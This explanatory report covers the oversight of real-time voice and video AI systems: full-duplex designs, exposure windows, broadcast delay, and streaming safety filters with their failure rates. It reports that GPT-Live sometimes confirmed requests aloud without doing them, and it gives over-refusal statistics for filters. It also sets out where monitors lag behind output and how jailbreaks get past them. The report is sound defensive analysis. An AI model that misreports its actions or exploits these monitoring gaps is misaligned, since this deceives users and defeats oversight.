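# Overseeing AI systems that talk and react to video in real time

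## How real-time voice and video systems work

Real-time voice and video systems are AI systems that talk with a person, and in some cases follow live video, producing output while the input is still arriving. The newest can listen and speak at the same time, as people can on the telephone. In July 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice model of this kind, and in August the Chinese company ByteDance announced one that also reacts to live video. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week were already talking to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features.

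Overseeing an AI system means checking its inputs and outputs and stopping it when something goes wrong. For chatbots and AI agents, this has mostly meant checking finished units, such as a typed prompt, a completed reply, or a proposed action like sending an email. A person or a program can check each unit before it has any effect. When a model delivers speech while still generating it, there is no finished unit to check beforehand. How much this weakens oversight depends on how the system works, how fast it runs, and what else it does while it talks.

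### One question, three designs

Suppose someone asks a phone, "When does the last train to Leeds leave", pauses for most of a second, and adds, "on a Sunday?" How the phone responds depends on the design of its voice system.

In a *cascaded system*, three models work in sequence. A speech-to-text model transcribes the question, a large language model (the kind behind text chatbots) writes a reply, and a text-to-speech model turns the reply into sound. ChatGPT's original voice feature worked this way. Each model waits for the one before it, so the delays add up. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), an engineering account from OpenAI, adds that the chain ignores cues such as tone and pacing. The transcript reads the same whether or not the speaker sounds frightened of missing the train. The cascade is convenient for checking the exchange, though,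 because the whole question exists as text before the language model starts on it, and the whole reply can exist as text before anyone hears it.

A *speech-to-speech model* takes in audio and produces audio directly, which preserves tone and eliminates the handoffs. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode is a familiar example. The system still has to detect when the person has finished speaking. A small separate program, the turn detector, monitors the audio for silence and triggers the large model. Uberti and Malkani explain that triggering too early cuts the user off, while triggering too late makes the system feel sluggish. If the detector waits for only half a second of silence, a user who pauses before adding "on a Sunday" may hear the phone start reading out weekday trains over those words. If it waits a full second, every answer arrives at least a second late. Thinking Machines, an AI company,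 says in its May 2026 announcement *Interaction Models* that once the reply has begun, the model takes in nothing further until it finishes or the user interrupts. Engineers call such a system half-duplex because, like a walkie-talkie, it can't send and receive at the same time.

A *full-duplex* model receives and outputs audio continuously, with no detector to wait for. Silence is one of its possible outputs. During the pause before "on a Sunday", it may output silence or a quiet "mm", and it continues from there when the last words arrive. GPT‑Live, OpenAI's full-duplex model, chooses many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or call a tool.

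The third design still uses text. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes an open full-duplex model that works in frames of 80 milliseconds. In each frame, the language model inside it emits either a piece of text or a padding token, which stands for silence. One special token starts a spoken turn and another stops it. A speech decoder converts this text into sound one step behind. A side branch also transcribes the user, though the transcript does not feed back into the language model. As a fallback, a set of rules uses the transcript to force the model to start or stop speaking when it fails to do so itself. OpenAI's version for outside developers also supplies transcripts, response text and optional turn detection, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). A program can therefore still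 check text, but it can no longer count on having the complete text before the user hears anything.

### Two hundred milliseconds at a time

Thinking Machines has published the clearest description of how a model can receive input and produce output at the same time. Its research model, TML-Interaction-Small, replaces the turn with a *micro-turn*, alternating between 200 milliseconds of input and 200 milliseconds of output.

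1. The user's device sends the latest 200 milliseconds of sound, video and any typed text to the server as a small request of its own.
2. The server appends this slice to a single long sequence, which it holds in the memory of its graphics processors for the whole session. It does not have to reload the conversation each time.
3. Lightweight layers convert the sound and the image patches into a form that the main network can process alongside text. Many other systems use large separate encoders for this; Thinking Machines trained all the parts together from scratch.
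4. The network generates the next 200 milliseconds of output, which may be speech, text or silence.
5. The output joins the same sequence, the next slice of input arrives, and the cycle starts again.

The user experiences the two streams as simultaneous, but the model processes them as one interleaved sequence that preserves the timing of every silence and overlap. If the pause before "on a Sunday" lasts 800 milliseconds, it spans four micro-turns, and the model could have started talking in any of them. Nothing outside the model signals it to wait. Because the model can start speaking in any micro-turn, a user can also ask it to translate live or to interrupt whenever they say something wrong.

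This arrangement requires every slice to arrive and leave on schedule. TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) but uses only 12 billion at a time, and Thinking Machines acknowledges that its larger models are too slow to serve this way. Very long sessions are also difficult because continuous audio and video add context quickly. A poor network connection degrades the experience.

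### The background model

A model small enough to keep pace with speech is often too weak to answer the user's question. Thinking Machines and OpenAI both deal with this by adding a second model. The live model keeps the conversation going while a slower, more capable *background model* reasons, searches the web and works with other software.

In Thinking Machines' design, the live model sends the background model the request and the full conversation so far. The background model streams back results as it produces them, and the live model works them into its speech at a point that suits what the user is doing. The live model would hand over the train question, since the answer is in an online timetable. The phone might say "let me check that", and the user could add that they have a bicycle while they wait.

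OpenAI built GPT‑Live around the same division, as Uberti and Malkani describe. Audio travels between the user's device and the voice model on a dedicated fast path. Delegated questions, tool calls and the application's own rules run asynchronously, so the audio never waits for them. To get delegated results back sooner, the server opens a session with the background model as soon as the call begins and loads the conversation's initial context into it. The engineers also cut buffering wherever they found it. Audio delivery in the new system is as smooth at the 95th percentile, close to its worst, as it was at the median in the old one. Less buffering benefits users, but it also removes small accidental delays in which an oversight check could have run.

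The server can also switch to another copy of the model during a call. When a conversation grows too long for the model's memory, the server compresses the earlier part, starts a second copy on the compressed version, and switches over once that copy has caught up. The user hears no break, but the speech then comes from a copy that has only the compressed version of the earlier part.

Much of what the user hears depends on the background model, according to OpenAI's own tests. In a test of telephone-style customer support, the same voice model solved about 37 percent of tasks with the quickest background setting and about 65 percent with the most thorough one, which took roughly 385 seconds per task instead of 225. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*, a press account of the launch, reports that GPT‑Live scored 84.2 percent on GPQA, a test of expert-level science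 questions, against 45.3 percent for Advanced Voice Mode. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts online, the scores were 75.2 and 0.7 percent. These two comparisons are weaker evidence because the voice model and the background model both changed, so they cannot isolate the effect of either. Users now choose the background model and its effort with the controls they use for text chat, and developers can attach a model of their choice, including one from another company.

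Because of this split, what the system says about the work is produced separately from the work itself. In NVIDIA's model, a developer can write a stock phrase for each tool, and the system speaks it as soon as a call to that tool begins. NVIDIA advises choosing a phrase long enough to cover the wait. The phrase shows only that a call has started, not how it is going. Some developers found that GPT‑Live occasionally confirmed a request aloud without ever passing it to the background model, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*, a Spanish-language trade report. These accounts are anecdotal and nobody has given a rate, but they are a reason not to treat what the system says as a record of what the background model did.

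### How short the gaps are

In a spoken exchange, latency is the time between the end of the user's sentence and the start of the system's response. Thinking Machines reports a latency of 0.40 seconds for its own model on FD-bench, which tests conversational timing. The company reports 0.57 seconds for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 1.18 seconds for OpenAI's GPT‑Realtime‑2, both at their minimal reasoning settings. At higher reasoning settings, the same two models took 0.94 and 1.63 seconds.

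Thinking Machines published these latency figures for its own system and its rivals' systems. It probably measured them itself, since it credits outside organisations for some other results in its table but not for the latencies. The figures also predate OpenAI's GPT‑Live, for which OpenAI claims "sub-second responsiveness" and much lower latency than the GPT‑Realtime line.

People reply faster than these models. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) reports an average gap of about 200 milliseconds between yes-or-no questions and their answers across ten languages. Some answers began before the question had ended. Thinking Machines' model takes about twice as long as that average and GPT‑Realtime‑2 about six times as long, though yes-or-no questions between acquaintances are easier to answer quickly than most of what people ask a chatbot.

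All such latency figures measure when sound starts, but a system with a background model can start with a filler phrase and deliver the substance many seconds later. A short latency also doesn't show that a system is full-duplex. OpenAI's older GPT‑Realtime‑1.5, a turn-based model, scored 0.59 seconds in the same table, half the figure for its successor. Even a fast turn-based system has a boundary between question and answer, whereas a full-duplex system can begin new output while the user is mid-sentence, so the gap that latency measures may not exist.

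### Live video, and who offers it

Chatbots that accept live video are older than full-duplex ones. ChatGPT's Advanced mode gained a camera button in December 2024. In *OpenAI*, a short blog note, the programmer Simon Willison reported that he introduced his chickens to it by name and it identified each of them later in the conversation. But a turn-based system can accept video without being able to react to it, because its detector responds only to sound. In an example from Thinking Machines, a user asks such a system to count push-ups. It replies "Sure thing!" and then stays silent because no spoken cue follows.

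A model that processes video in micro-turns can start talking in response to something in the picture. Thinking Machines demonstrated this in May 2026 and knew of no commercial service that could do it with speech. Three months later, ByteDance's research division announced SeedRealtime, a full-duplex model for sound and video together. In one demonstration from ByteDance Seed's *SeedRealtime Audio-Visual Full-Duplex LLM Released* (2026), a user pours whole coffee beans into an espresso machine's filter holder, and the model interrupts to tell them to grind the beans first. Its developers say responses to video are harder to time because speech contains pauses that hint at when to respond, whereas a camera picture changes constantly and gives no such cue. ByteDance says that human evaluators found half as many timing problems as with cascaded models, and that the system is "fully rolled out".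 The announcement gives no latency and names no app, so the scale of the deployment is hard to judge.

OpenAI, by contrast, launched GPT‑Live for voice alone and promised video later. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* still listed video and screen sharing only under the older Advanced mode, which leaves the menu on 11 December. According to a Brazilian press report, Exame's *ChatGPT encerra modo de voz Avançado; GPT-Live vira padrão* (2026), live video will keep running on the Advanced technology until GPT‑Live can take it over, and OpenAI has set no date. ChatGPT therefore offers both full-duplex conversation and live video, but for now not in the same mode.

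| System | Speech in and out at once | Live video | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Voice, Live mode (GPT‑Live‑1.1) | Yes | No | Available to the public; takes over from the older modes on 11 December |
| ChatGPT Voice, Advanced mode | No | Yes, in the phone apps for eligible subscribers | Leaves the menu on 11 December; its video technology stays in use |
| SeedRealtime (ByteDance) | Yes | Yes | Fully deployed, by ByteDance's account |
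| TML-Interaction-Small (Thinking Machines) | Yes | Yes | Announced in May as a research preview, with wider release planned for later in 2026 |
| NemotronLabs VoiceChat (NVIDIA) | Yes | No | Open model, free to download |

Google's position is less clear. Its Gemini 3.1 Flash Live handled streamed video in Thinking Machines' tests, but Rao (2026), in *ChatGPT Voice can now supercharge your desktop tasks*, wrote in July that the Gemini Live app could not yet match GPT‑Live in listening, speaking and coordinating tasks at once. Rao was writing about the arrival of GPT‑Live in ChatGPT's desktop apps, where a user can start tasks on the computer and direct several AI agents by voice, so a misheard sentence can have more serious consequences. For voice alone, nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT already uses the full-duplex model, according to OpenAI, as reported by Exame.

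### Review, filtering and intervention

Oversight of such a system can take three forms, and each grew up around the finished turn.

*Human review* means that a person reads or listens to a system's input or output and judges it, either before it takes effect or afterwards from a record. A turn gives the reviewer a piece of conversation with a beginning, an end and a known speaker. Reviewing the train question in a cascaded system means reading two lines of text, and the reviewer can, in principle, hold back the second until satisfied with it. A reviewer can't hold back a reply that the user has already half heard. Even later review takes some reconstruction, because GPT‑Live's servers have to infer from overlapping speech where one message stopped and the next began.

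*Content filtering* uses a program, usually a classifier, to check material against a list of prohibited kinds and then pass, block or replace it. In the simplest arrangement, one filter reads the whole prompt before the model answers and another reads the whole reply before the user sees it. A cascaded voice system can place these filters on either side of the language model. Text chatbots have long displayed their replies word by word, before a filter could read the whole reply, but the prompt is complete and the application can remove a bad reply from the screen. In full-duplex speech, the user's input may still be arriving when the model responds, and the application can't erase words the user has already heard. For example, when a voice assistant is telling someone what to do with leftover pills and has generated "take the whole bottle", a filter must pass or stop those words before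 the assistant generates "back to the pharmacy".

*Intervention* is any act, by a person or a program, that changes or halts what a system is doing while it does it, such as cutting off speech, steering an answer elsewhere, ending a session, or refusing an action. In systems that take turns, the obvious time to intervene was between turns, when the system was waiting anyway. GPT‑Live has no such pauses, so OpenAI built safeguards that operate while the model is speaking. They can steer it towards a safer response, put safety messages on the screen, or end the conversation in higher-risk cases. Software can also make an action wait, even when speech cannot. When a step in a connected app needs the user's permission, ChatGPT Voice on the web and on phones shows the request on the screen, and the user has to approve it by pressing a button rather than by saying yes aloud.

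## How much output escapes before a check can act

If a voice assistant tells someone to swallow a whole bottle of pills, a filter may catch it only after the person has heard part of the sentence. The *exposure window* is the time during which a person sees or hears prohibited output before something stops it. It differs from latency, which measures only how soon a reply starts. A system can start answering in 0.4 seconds and then play six seconds of a dangerous sentence before the filter reacts, while a slower system that checks each reply for several seconds before playing it can stop dangerous output before the user hears any of it.

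### Checks before, during and after delivery

A check that finishes before delivery stops any violation it recognises from reaching the listener. Cascaded systems allow such a check, but OpenAI's own safeguards for GPT‑Live run while the model talks. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* recommends a similar approach for most outside applications, in which a program reads the transcript as it arrives and intervenes when something breaks the rules. A check after delivery comes too late to protect the listener, but it can still keep a recording from spreading or lead to action against an account.

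Developers can also check the input before the model answers it. On OpenAI's turn-based service, the Realtime API, they can switch off automatic replies. The server still detects when the user has finished, but the model doesn't respond until the developer's program has checked the request and asked for a response. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* says this adds some latency but gives developers control over inputs. GPT‑Live itself determines when to speak, so OpenAI's developer guide *Migrate to GPT-Live* advises removing code that triggers responses.

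### The arithmetic of exposure

For a check that runs during delivery, start a clock when the model produces the first moment of prohibited output, and let

- *w* be the wait until there is enough output to judge,
- *c* the time the classifier takes to reach a verdict,
- *s* the time it takes to stop playback after the verdict,
- *b* the buffer, the delay between producing output and delivering it.

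The user starts to hear the prohibited material at time *b*, and playback stops at time *w + c + s*. The exposure is the difference, or zero if the stop comes first:

exposure = max(0, *w + c + s − b*)

The formula assumes that the filter reaches the right verdict. If it misses, the user hears everything.

At 150 words a minute, one word lasts 0.4 seconds. If the classifier takes 0.3 seconds and stopping the speech takes another 0.2, about one word gets through. If the classifier needs a full 15-word sentence, waiting for it adds six seconds.

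| What the filter must hear | *w* | *b* | Exposure | Words heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One banned word | 0.4 s | 0 s | 0.9 s | About 2 |
| One banned word | 0.4 s | 1 s | 0 s | None |
| A 15-word sentence | 6 s | 0 s | 6.5 s | About 16 |
| A 15-word sentence | 6 s | 1 s | 5.5 s | About 14 |
| A 15-word sentence | 6 s | 7 s | 0 s | None |

Speeding up a classifier that judges whole sentences hardly helps, because halving its time saves only 0.15 seconds out of 6.5. Judging shorter pieces, which the next section covers, or using a longer buffer saves much more.

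Buffering output for *b* seconds makes the user wait *b* seconds longer to hear it. With a one-second buffer, Thinking Machines' research model would respond in 1.40 seconds instead of 0.40, making it slower than OpenAI's turn-based GPT‑Realtime‑2. Even then, most of the bad sentence would still get through. The delay is especially harmful in full-duplex conversation, where a murmured "mm" or a live correction would arrive a second late and overlap whatever the user was saying by then.

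### Audio that waits in a queue

Some systems generate speech faster than they play it, which creates a buffer without making the user wait. A turn-based model can do this because it has the whole question before it starts to reply. OpenAI states in its Realtime API reference that the server produces audio faster than real time, and Microsoft, which offers the service through its own cloud, repeats the statement. A filter can check the queued audio while the user listens to the beginning of the reply.

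Neither company gives a ratio, but an assumed one shows how the queue behaves. If generation runs at *r* times the speed of playback, a sentence that belongs *p* seconds into the reply has a buffer of

*b = p*(1 − 1/*r*)

If *r* = 3 and a dangerous 15-word sentence starts six seconds into the spoken reply, the model produces its first word after two seconds, four seconds before the user would hear it. The model finishes the sentence two seconds later, and the classifier and the stop take another half second, so the filter blocks the sentence 1.5 seconds before it would be heard. If the same sentence opens the reply, the queue is still empty and the user hears about six words before the audio stops. On these assumptions, roughly the first four seconds of every reply lack full protection.

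OpenAI's toolkit for turn-based voice agents relies on this head start. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* explains that, by default, a developer's checks run on the transcript after every 100 characters and again when the transcript is complete. Speaking the text usually takes longer than generating it, so the checks often cut off unsafe speech before the user hears it, though OpenAI gives no rate. A hundred characters is about 17 words, or nearly seven seconds of speech. Developers in effect choose *w*, because they can lengthen the interval to 500 characters, which is more than half a minute of speech, or run the check only once, at the end.

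A queue helps only if the unplayed audio in it can be dropped. When the user connects by phone or through WebRTC, a standard for live audio in browsers, OpenAI's server manages the queue and drops the unplayed part if the user interrupts. Over a WebSocket, a general-purpose two-way data connection, the developer's software holds the audio and has to stop playback itself, as OpenAI explains. If the software is slow to stop, the delay adds to *s*.

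Full-duplex models can't generate output far in advance, because what they should say in two seconds depends on what the user does until then. They therefore produce each slice of output just before it is needed. Uberti and Malkani write that GPT‑Live has to deliver every audio frame on schedule. *Wan-Streamer v0.1* (2026), a paper on a model that takes in and generates live video with sound, describes slices as short as 160 milliseconds, or four frames of video. The model responds in about 200 milliseconds, and the network round trip adds 350. The network delay doesn't give a filter on the server extra time, because a command to stop has to travel over the same network as the output.

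GPT‑Live can have a small queue of unplayed audio. OpenAI warns developers that the server can finish generating while the user's player still has a second of audio left. One second is just enough to catch a single banned word in the table above, if the application can clear the player that quickly, but far too short to catch a sentence.

Developers who need to check every GPT‑Live utterance before anyone hears it therefore have to add the delay themselves. OpenAI advises them to hold the audio in the player or in a relay before it, split it at pauses, wait for each segment's transcript, and play only the segments that pass. If a segment fails, or its transcript or verdict doesn't arrive in time, the application discards it and plays a safe fallback. This doesn't guarantee that a complete answer is checked before playback starts, because the model may pause partway through. The discarded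 speech also stays in the model's record of the conversation, so the model may continue as though the user had heard it.

### Runway's moderation of live video

Runway, a company whose models generate video from text and images, has built a filter for video that the viewer watches as the model makes it. For ordinary clips, Runway checks the user's prompt and any uploaded picture, generates the clip, checks the result, and only then shows it. A live stream reaches the viewer before that last check can run. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, describes what the company designed and tested in its place, ahead of the release of more powerful real-time models:

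1. Classifiers check the user's input before generation starts. They have to work faster than they do for ordinary clips, since the user expects an immediate response.
2. While the stream plays, Runway sends frames from it to another classifier and halts the stream if that classifier finds prohibited content.
3. Before the user can download or share the video, a final check looks at the whole of it, because a frame that seems fine alone can be a problem in context.

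The company Zentropi built the frame classifier, CoPE-B, on the open model Gemma 4. CoPE-B has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for each judgement, which makes it about as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model. A review takes less than 0.5 seconds on average.

McDowell gives the resulting exposure as less than a second in one sentence and less than half a second in another. The longer figure is safer for planning because half a second is the average time for the safety review alone. The viewer's exposure also includes the wait for a frame to reach the classifier and the time to halt the stream. Some reviews also take longer than average, and the slowest ones cause the longest exposures.

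In Runway's tests, the input check blocked the most problematic content. Borderline requests, which are more likely to pass that check, sometimes produced glimpses of prohibited material, such as women's nipples, before the stream stopped. McDowell reports no counts, so it's unclear how often this happened. Besides checking the stream, Runway filters its training data, trains its models to avoid certain categories of content, and automatically suspends accounts that repeatedly break its rules. It also compares everything users provide with databases of known child sexual abuse material and runs a separate classifier to find new material. Both of these checks act on the input, so when they block something, no output is shown.

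A single frame of video is often enough to judge, which keeps *w* shorter than it is for speech. This advantage shrinks when the problem lies in a sequence of frames. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues observe in *VSG-Safe* that sexual or violent content in generated video is often spread across frames and depends on how the people and objects relate to one another. A filter that needs three seconds of video to recognise a scene has a *w* of three seconds. Runway's final check can catch such a scene, but only after the viewer has watched it.

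More output can also escape when checks are further apart. In the sample output from Google Cloud's *Live explicit content detection*, verdicts arrive about once a second, so a prohibited image that appears just after one verdict could stay on screen for most of a second before the next.

### Seven seconds on the radio

Live radio and television have long used a deliberate buffer. Call-in shows, for example, go out a few seconds late so that staff can remove a caller's remark before the audience hears it. EBSCO's *Tape-Delay Broadcasting* attributes the practice largely to the content rules of the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator. The traditional delay is about seven seconds, which according to Radio World's *A Push for a Longer Delay* gives the presenter enough time to react and press a button that deletes the offending material. The presenter's hearing, judgement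 and reach for the button correspond to *w*, *c* and *s*.

Some broadcasters wanted longer delays. The radio company Clear Channel installed systems that could hold up to 20 seconds of audio. The delay-unit maker Eventide raised one model's capacity from 8 seconds to 40 at broadcasters' request, according to another Radio World article. Operators can set how much each press of the button deletes. *The Dan Patrick Show*, an American sports programme, used a 40-second delay and deleted ten seconds per press, according to TV Technology's *Symetrix AirTools 6100 cleans up ‘Dan Patrick Show’*. The show aired on so many stations that its technical supplier thought a single missed profanity would be catastrophic.

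Broadcast delay works because the audience doesn't talk back. The presenter and the caller talk without delay, and only the listeners at home hear them late. Someone talking to an AI system is both a listener and a participant, so they would have to wait through the delay. Seven seconds is 35 times the usual gap between a question and its answer. The method is better suited to an AI character that talks with one person in front of an online audience. The audience can see the conversation seven seconds late, but the delay doesn't protect the person talking to the character.

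### Whether a short exposure is harmless

Even less than a second of unchecked output can do harm, depending on how quickly the harmful part gets across and whether anyone can undo the effect.

An adult who types a suggestive prompt and sees a nipple for half a second is probably harmed little, though a longer scene would be worse. But at 25 frames a second, half a second of video contains 12 complete pictures. If they show a real person who never agreed to appear that way, one picture is enough to humiliate them. A viewer who was recording the screen keeps the pictures even if Runway's final check blocks the download.

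A single wrong word can make spoken dosing instructions dangerous. If the system wrongly says "Take four tablets", half a second of unchecked speech is long enough for the listener to hear "four". Stopping the speech can also create a mistake. If the full sentence is "Most people can take four a day, but with your kidneys you should take two", a stop after "day" leaves the listener with the wrong number. There is usually time to correct it, because the harm comes only when the person takes the tablets. The application can also avoid generating the critical words live. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* recommends playing a verified recording when a greeting or legal disclosure needs exact wording, and the same technique would suit a dose.

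A correction can't undo the harm once the wrong person has heard a password, and even part of one helps an attacker. If each digit of a four-digit PIN takes 0.4 seconds to say, an exposure of 0.8 seconds reveals two digits and cuts the possible codes from 10,000 to 100. A filter may need all four digits and the words around them to tell a PIN from an order number, and without a buffer, the caller has heard the whole code by then. Keeping the secret from the voice model is much more dependable than filtering its speech. OpenAI warns that the assistant may repeat information an application passes to it during a call, and advises developers to keep credentials in the backend, where their own software can verify a PIN without the voice model receiving it.

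## Filters that judge unfinished speech

A filter that waits for a complete sentence before judging it can let about 16 words through, while one that reacts to a single word lets through about two. A *streaming filter* reduces the number by judging speech in smaller pieces. It is a classifier that runs while the model is still producing output and classifies what the model has produced so far.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen group at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a filter of this kind that later researchers use as their yardstick. It works in three steps:

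1. The application sends the user's prompt to the chat model and to the filter at the same time. The filter labels the prompt, and the application decides whether to go on.
2. If it does, every token the chat model writes (a word or a piece of one) goes straight to the filter.
3. The filter labels each token safe, unsafe or controversial, and the application can stop the reply at any point.

In a voice system, the tokens can come from the text the model writes before it speaks or from a running transcript of its speech.

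Suppose someone asks a voice assistant how to clean a stained bath, and it begins, "You could mix the bleach with ammonia". So far this is dangerous advice, but it becomes a warning if the sentence continues "if you wanted to fill the bathroom with poisonous gas". Those ten words take four seconds to say, and a filter that has to decide before they are spoken must guess. Stopping the speech at that point is also harmful, because the listener has heard the dangerous half and never gets the warning. A filter can also make the opposite error and let dangerous advice through. "Bleach and ammonia give off a poisonous gas, so shut the window before you mix them" sounds like safety advice until its last few words.

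A filter is more accurate when it waits for more words, but this increases *w*, the part of the exposure that comes from waiting. Researchers have tried several ways to improve accuracy using only the words already available.

### One sentence at a time

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) filters a chat model's reply sentence by sentence, because a single token carries too little meaning to judge and waiting for the whole reply takes too long. The filter holds each sentence in a small buffer until it passes, working one sentence behind the model. While the model writes its second sentence, the filter checks the first one together with the user's question. If the first sentence passes, it appears on the screen, and the filter checks the first two sentences together while the model writes the third.

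Most safety datasets label whole replies, so a filter trained on them learns what harm looks like but not when it starts. Yu and colleagues therefore cut replies at their punctuation and labelled each partial reply by what it contained so far, taking extra samples from around the sentence where harm first appeared. The resulting dataset, StreamSafe, has 62,000 full and partial conversations. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on complete replies and then on partial ones as well. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, adding the partial replies raised the share of unsafe replies caught at the first sentence from 54 to 83 percent.

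Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5 percent of unsafe replies within two sentences. It wrongly flagged 7.41 percent of safe replies at some point, ranging from about 4 to 15 percent by test set. GPT‑5.5, which did the same job without special training, wrongly flagged between 7 and 29 percent of them.

The 90.5 percent figure is based on sentences counted from the start of the reply rather than from the first harmful sentence. If the first sentence is harmful and the filter flags only the second, the user has already seen the first.

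Each SentGuard check takes 36 milliseconds on average. A chat model that writes 160 tokens a second needs 62.5 milliseconds for a typical ten-token sentence, so the filter finishes checking one sentence before the model finishes the next, and it adds only 36 milliseconds to the whole reply. In speech, ten tokens are seven or eight words, or about three seconds of talking. A full-duplex model generates speech roughly as fast as it plays it, so the user would wait those three seconds for the buffer to fill. Yu and colleagues tested SentGuard only on text, and they note that audio has no explicit sentence boundaries and would need to be divided differently.

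### Forecasting the rest of the reply

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamGuard, a filter trained to estimate from a partial reply how harmful the finished reply is likely to be. Qwen3Guard's streaming version instead looks for the token at which a reply becomes unsafe.

To produce the training signal, the researchers took a partial reply and had four language models write four continuations each. An existing filter then scored every completed reply from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The training target for the partial reply is the average of the 16 scores:

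*v* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*₁₆) / 16

StreamGuard is trained to predict the average harm score of an unfinished reply's possible continuations. If 12 continuations of "You could mix the bleach with ammonia" give cleaning instructions and score 1, and four turn into warnings and score 0, the target is 0.75. An opening word such as "The" gets a low target even when the actual reply turned harmful, because most replies that start with it are harmless. Once trained, StreamGuard estimates the score without writing any continuations.

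The main timing test used 813 unsafe replies in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins. The 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard stopped 92.6 percent on time and 2.5 percent late, and missed 4.9 percent. Qwen3Guard's streaming filter of the same size stopped 89.9 percent on time and missed 7.9 percent. StreamGuard caught more unsafe replies without raising more false alarms on safe replies that resemble them, where its false-alarm rate was 4.5 percent, against 4.6 percent for Qwen3Guard.

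"On time" here means by the end of the marked sentence. That standard is reasonable for text in a buffer, but someone listening to live speech could hear an entire 15-word instruction and the stop would still count as on time. So the 92.6 percent can't be read as the share of harmful sentences that a listener would be spared. The filter's speed is hardly a concern, since the filters that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision and a spoken word lasts about 400 milliseconds.

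Forecasts also depend on which model writes the continuations. When a single small Qwen model wrote them all, the share of timely stops fell to 85.9 percent. Training on the worst of the 16 scores instead of their average raised the share to 95.1 percent, but false alarms rose to 6.8 percent. Because a forecast is based on typical replies, the filter would probably stop the bleach sentence, which scored 0.75, even when it was about to become a warning. Kavumba and colleagues tested only on text.

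### Reasoning before a block

Token filters can wrongly flag a phrase such as "how to overdose" in an answer about preventing overdoses. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a second check. A fast filter labels every token. When it labels one unsafe, the reply continues while a second copy of the filter, with an add-on trained for reasoning, predicts the rest of the reply, reasons about the whole, and labels it safe or unsafe. The application blocks the reply only if this second label is also "unsafe".

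GPT‑4o wrote the example predictions and reasoning for the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each prediction with the actual rest of the reply, and the researchers discarded the poor matches. They also used the reasoning examples to improve the fast filter, keeping only the part of each training update that pointed in the same direction as ordinary safety training.

The system was tested on GPT‑4o's replies to harmless but sensitive requests and to harmful requests disguised by four jailbreak methods, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's safety training. GPT‑5 judged the outcomes.

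| Replies from GPT‑4o | Fast filter as released | FreoStream | FreoStream without the reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 28.37% | 7.20% | 28.71% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 17.18% | 12.51% | 12.03% |

The reasoning step accounts for the whole drop in wrongful refusals. It can't help catch jailbreaks, because it can only overrule blocks and will sometimes overrule a correct one. The extra training of the fast filter produces the improvement against jailbreaks. Results followed the same pattern on replies from another model, DeepSeek‑R1, where wrongful refusals fell from 19.38 to 9.37 percent.

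These tests also used only text, and the design suits speech less well. The reasoning can run to 1,024 tokens, which would take about five seconds at an assumed 200 tokens a second, long enough to speak about 13 words. A text application can delete a sentence that fails the second check, but a voice application must either keep talking during the reasoning, which adds that time to the exposure, or fall silent until the check finishes. In the bleach example, the silence would come at the worst moment, just after "ammonia".

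### Signals from inside the model

SentGuard, StreamGuard and FreoStream are separate models that read finished tokens. The chat model has already extracted much of the meaning of those tokens. At every token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents the conversation so far. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) feeds the numbers from three layers into a small classifier, without changing the chat model. The classifier weights the layers differently from token to token and outputs risk scores for 29 categories, from drug crimes to unqualified medical advice.

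The simplest version scores each token on its own. Two others keep a memory of the conversation. One uses running averages over shorter and longer stretches, and the other uses a small recurrent network that updates a summary at each token. The researchers trained these versions on about 327,000 text and image examples, labeled by passage instead of by token.

Memory improves the judgement of replies. On one 9-billion-parameter chat model, the version without memory had an F1 score of 0.795, and the versions with memory scored 0.833 and 0.860. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter streaming filter scored 0.830 on the same tests. YuFeng-XGuard, a separate filter that writes out its reasoning, scored highest at 0.881.

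PGuard's main attraction is its low overhead. On a 122-billion-parameter chat model, it increased latency by at most 1.3 percent without memory and 2.4 percent with it. The largest increase on any model was 3.6 percent. By comparison, running a second large filter beside the chat model can raise total computation to 2.7 times that of the chat model alone.

Of the unsafe replies that PGuard caught, it flagged 86.3 percent within the first tenth of the reply. In a one-minute spoken answer, that is still up to six seconds of speech. PGuard may be this fast partly because the user's request often reveals the harm before the reply begins.

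Only someone who runs the chat model can read its internal signals, so PGuard is an option for OpenAI but not for a developer who rents GPT‑Live. Each new chat model also needs its own version of the classifier. Lin and colleagues warn that some attacks, possibly including elaborate role-play, may leave no clear trace in the layers PGuard reads. They tested PGuard on text and images. A speech-to-speech model's layers must also carry information about sound, so the same method might one day detect tone or a child's voice, though this is still a guess.

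### A second model in parallel

A filter that needs little compute can check everything and send only the replies it flags to a filter that needs more. Lin and colleagues used PGuard as the first filter and YuFeng-XGuard as the second. On a set of ordinary harmless requests, PGuard flagged 0.215 percent of replies, so YuFeng-XGuard rarely had to run. Its review reduced the number of blocked replies from about 60 to 16.

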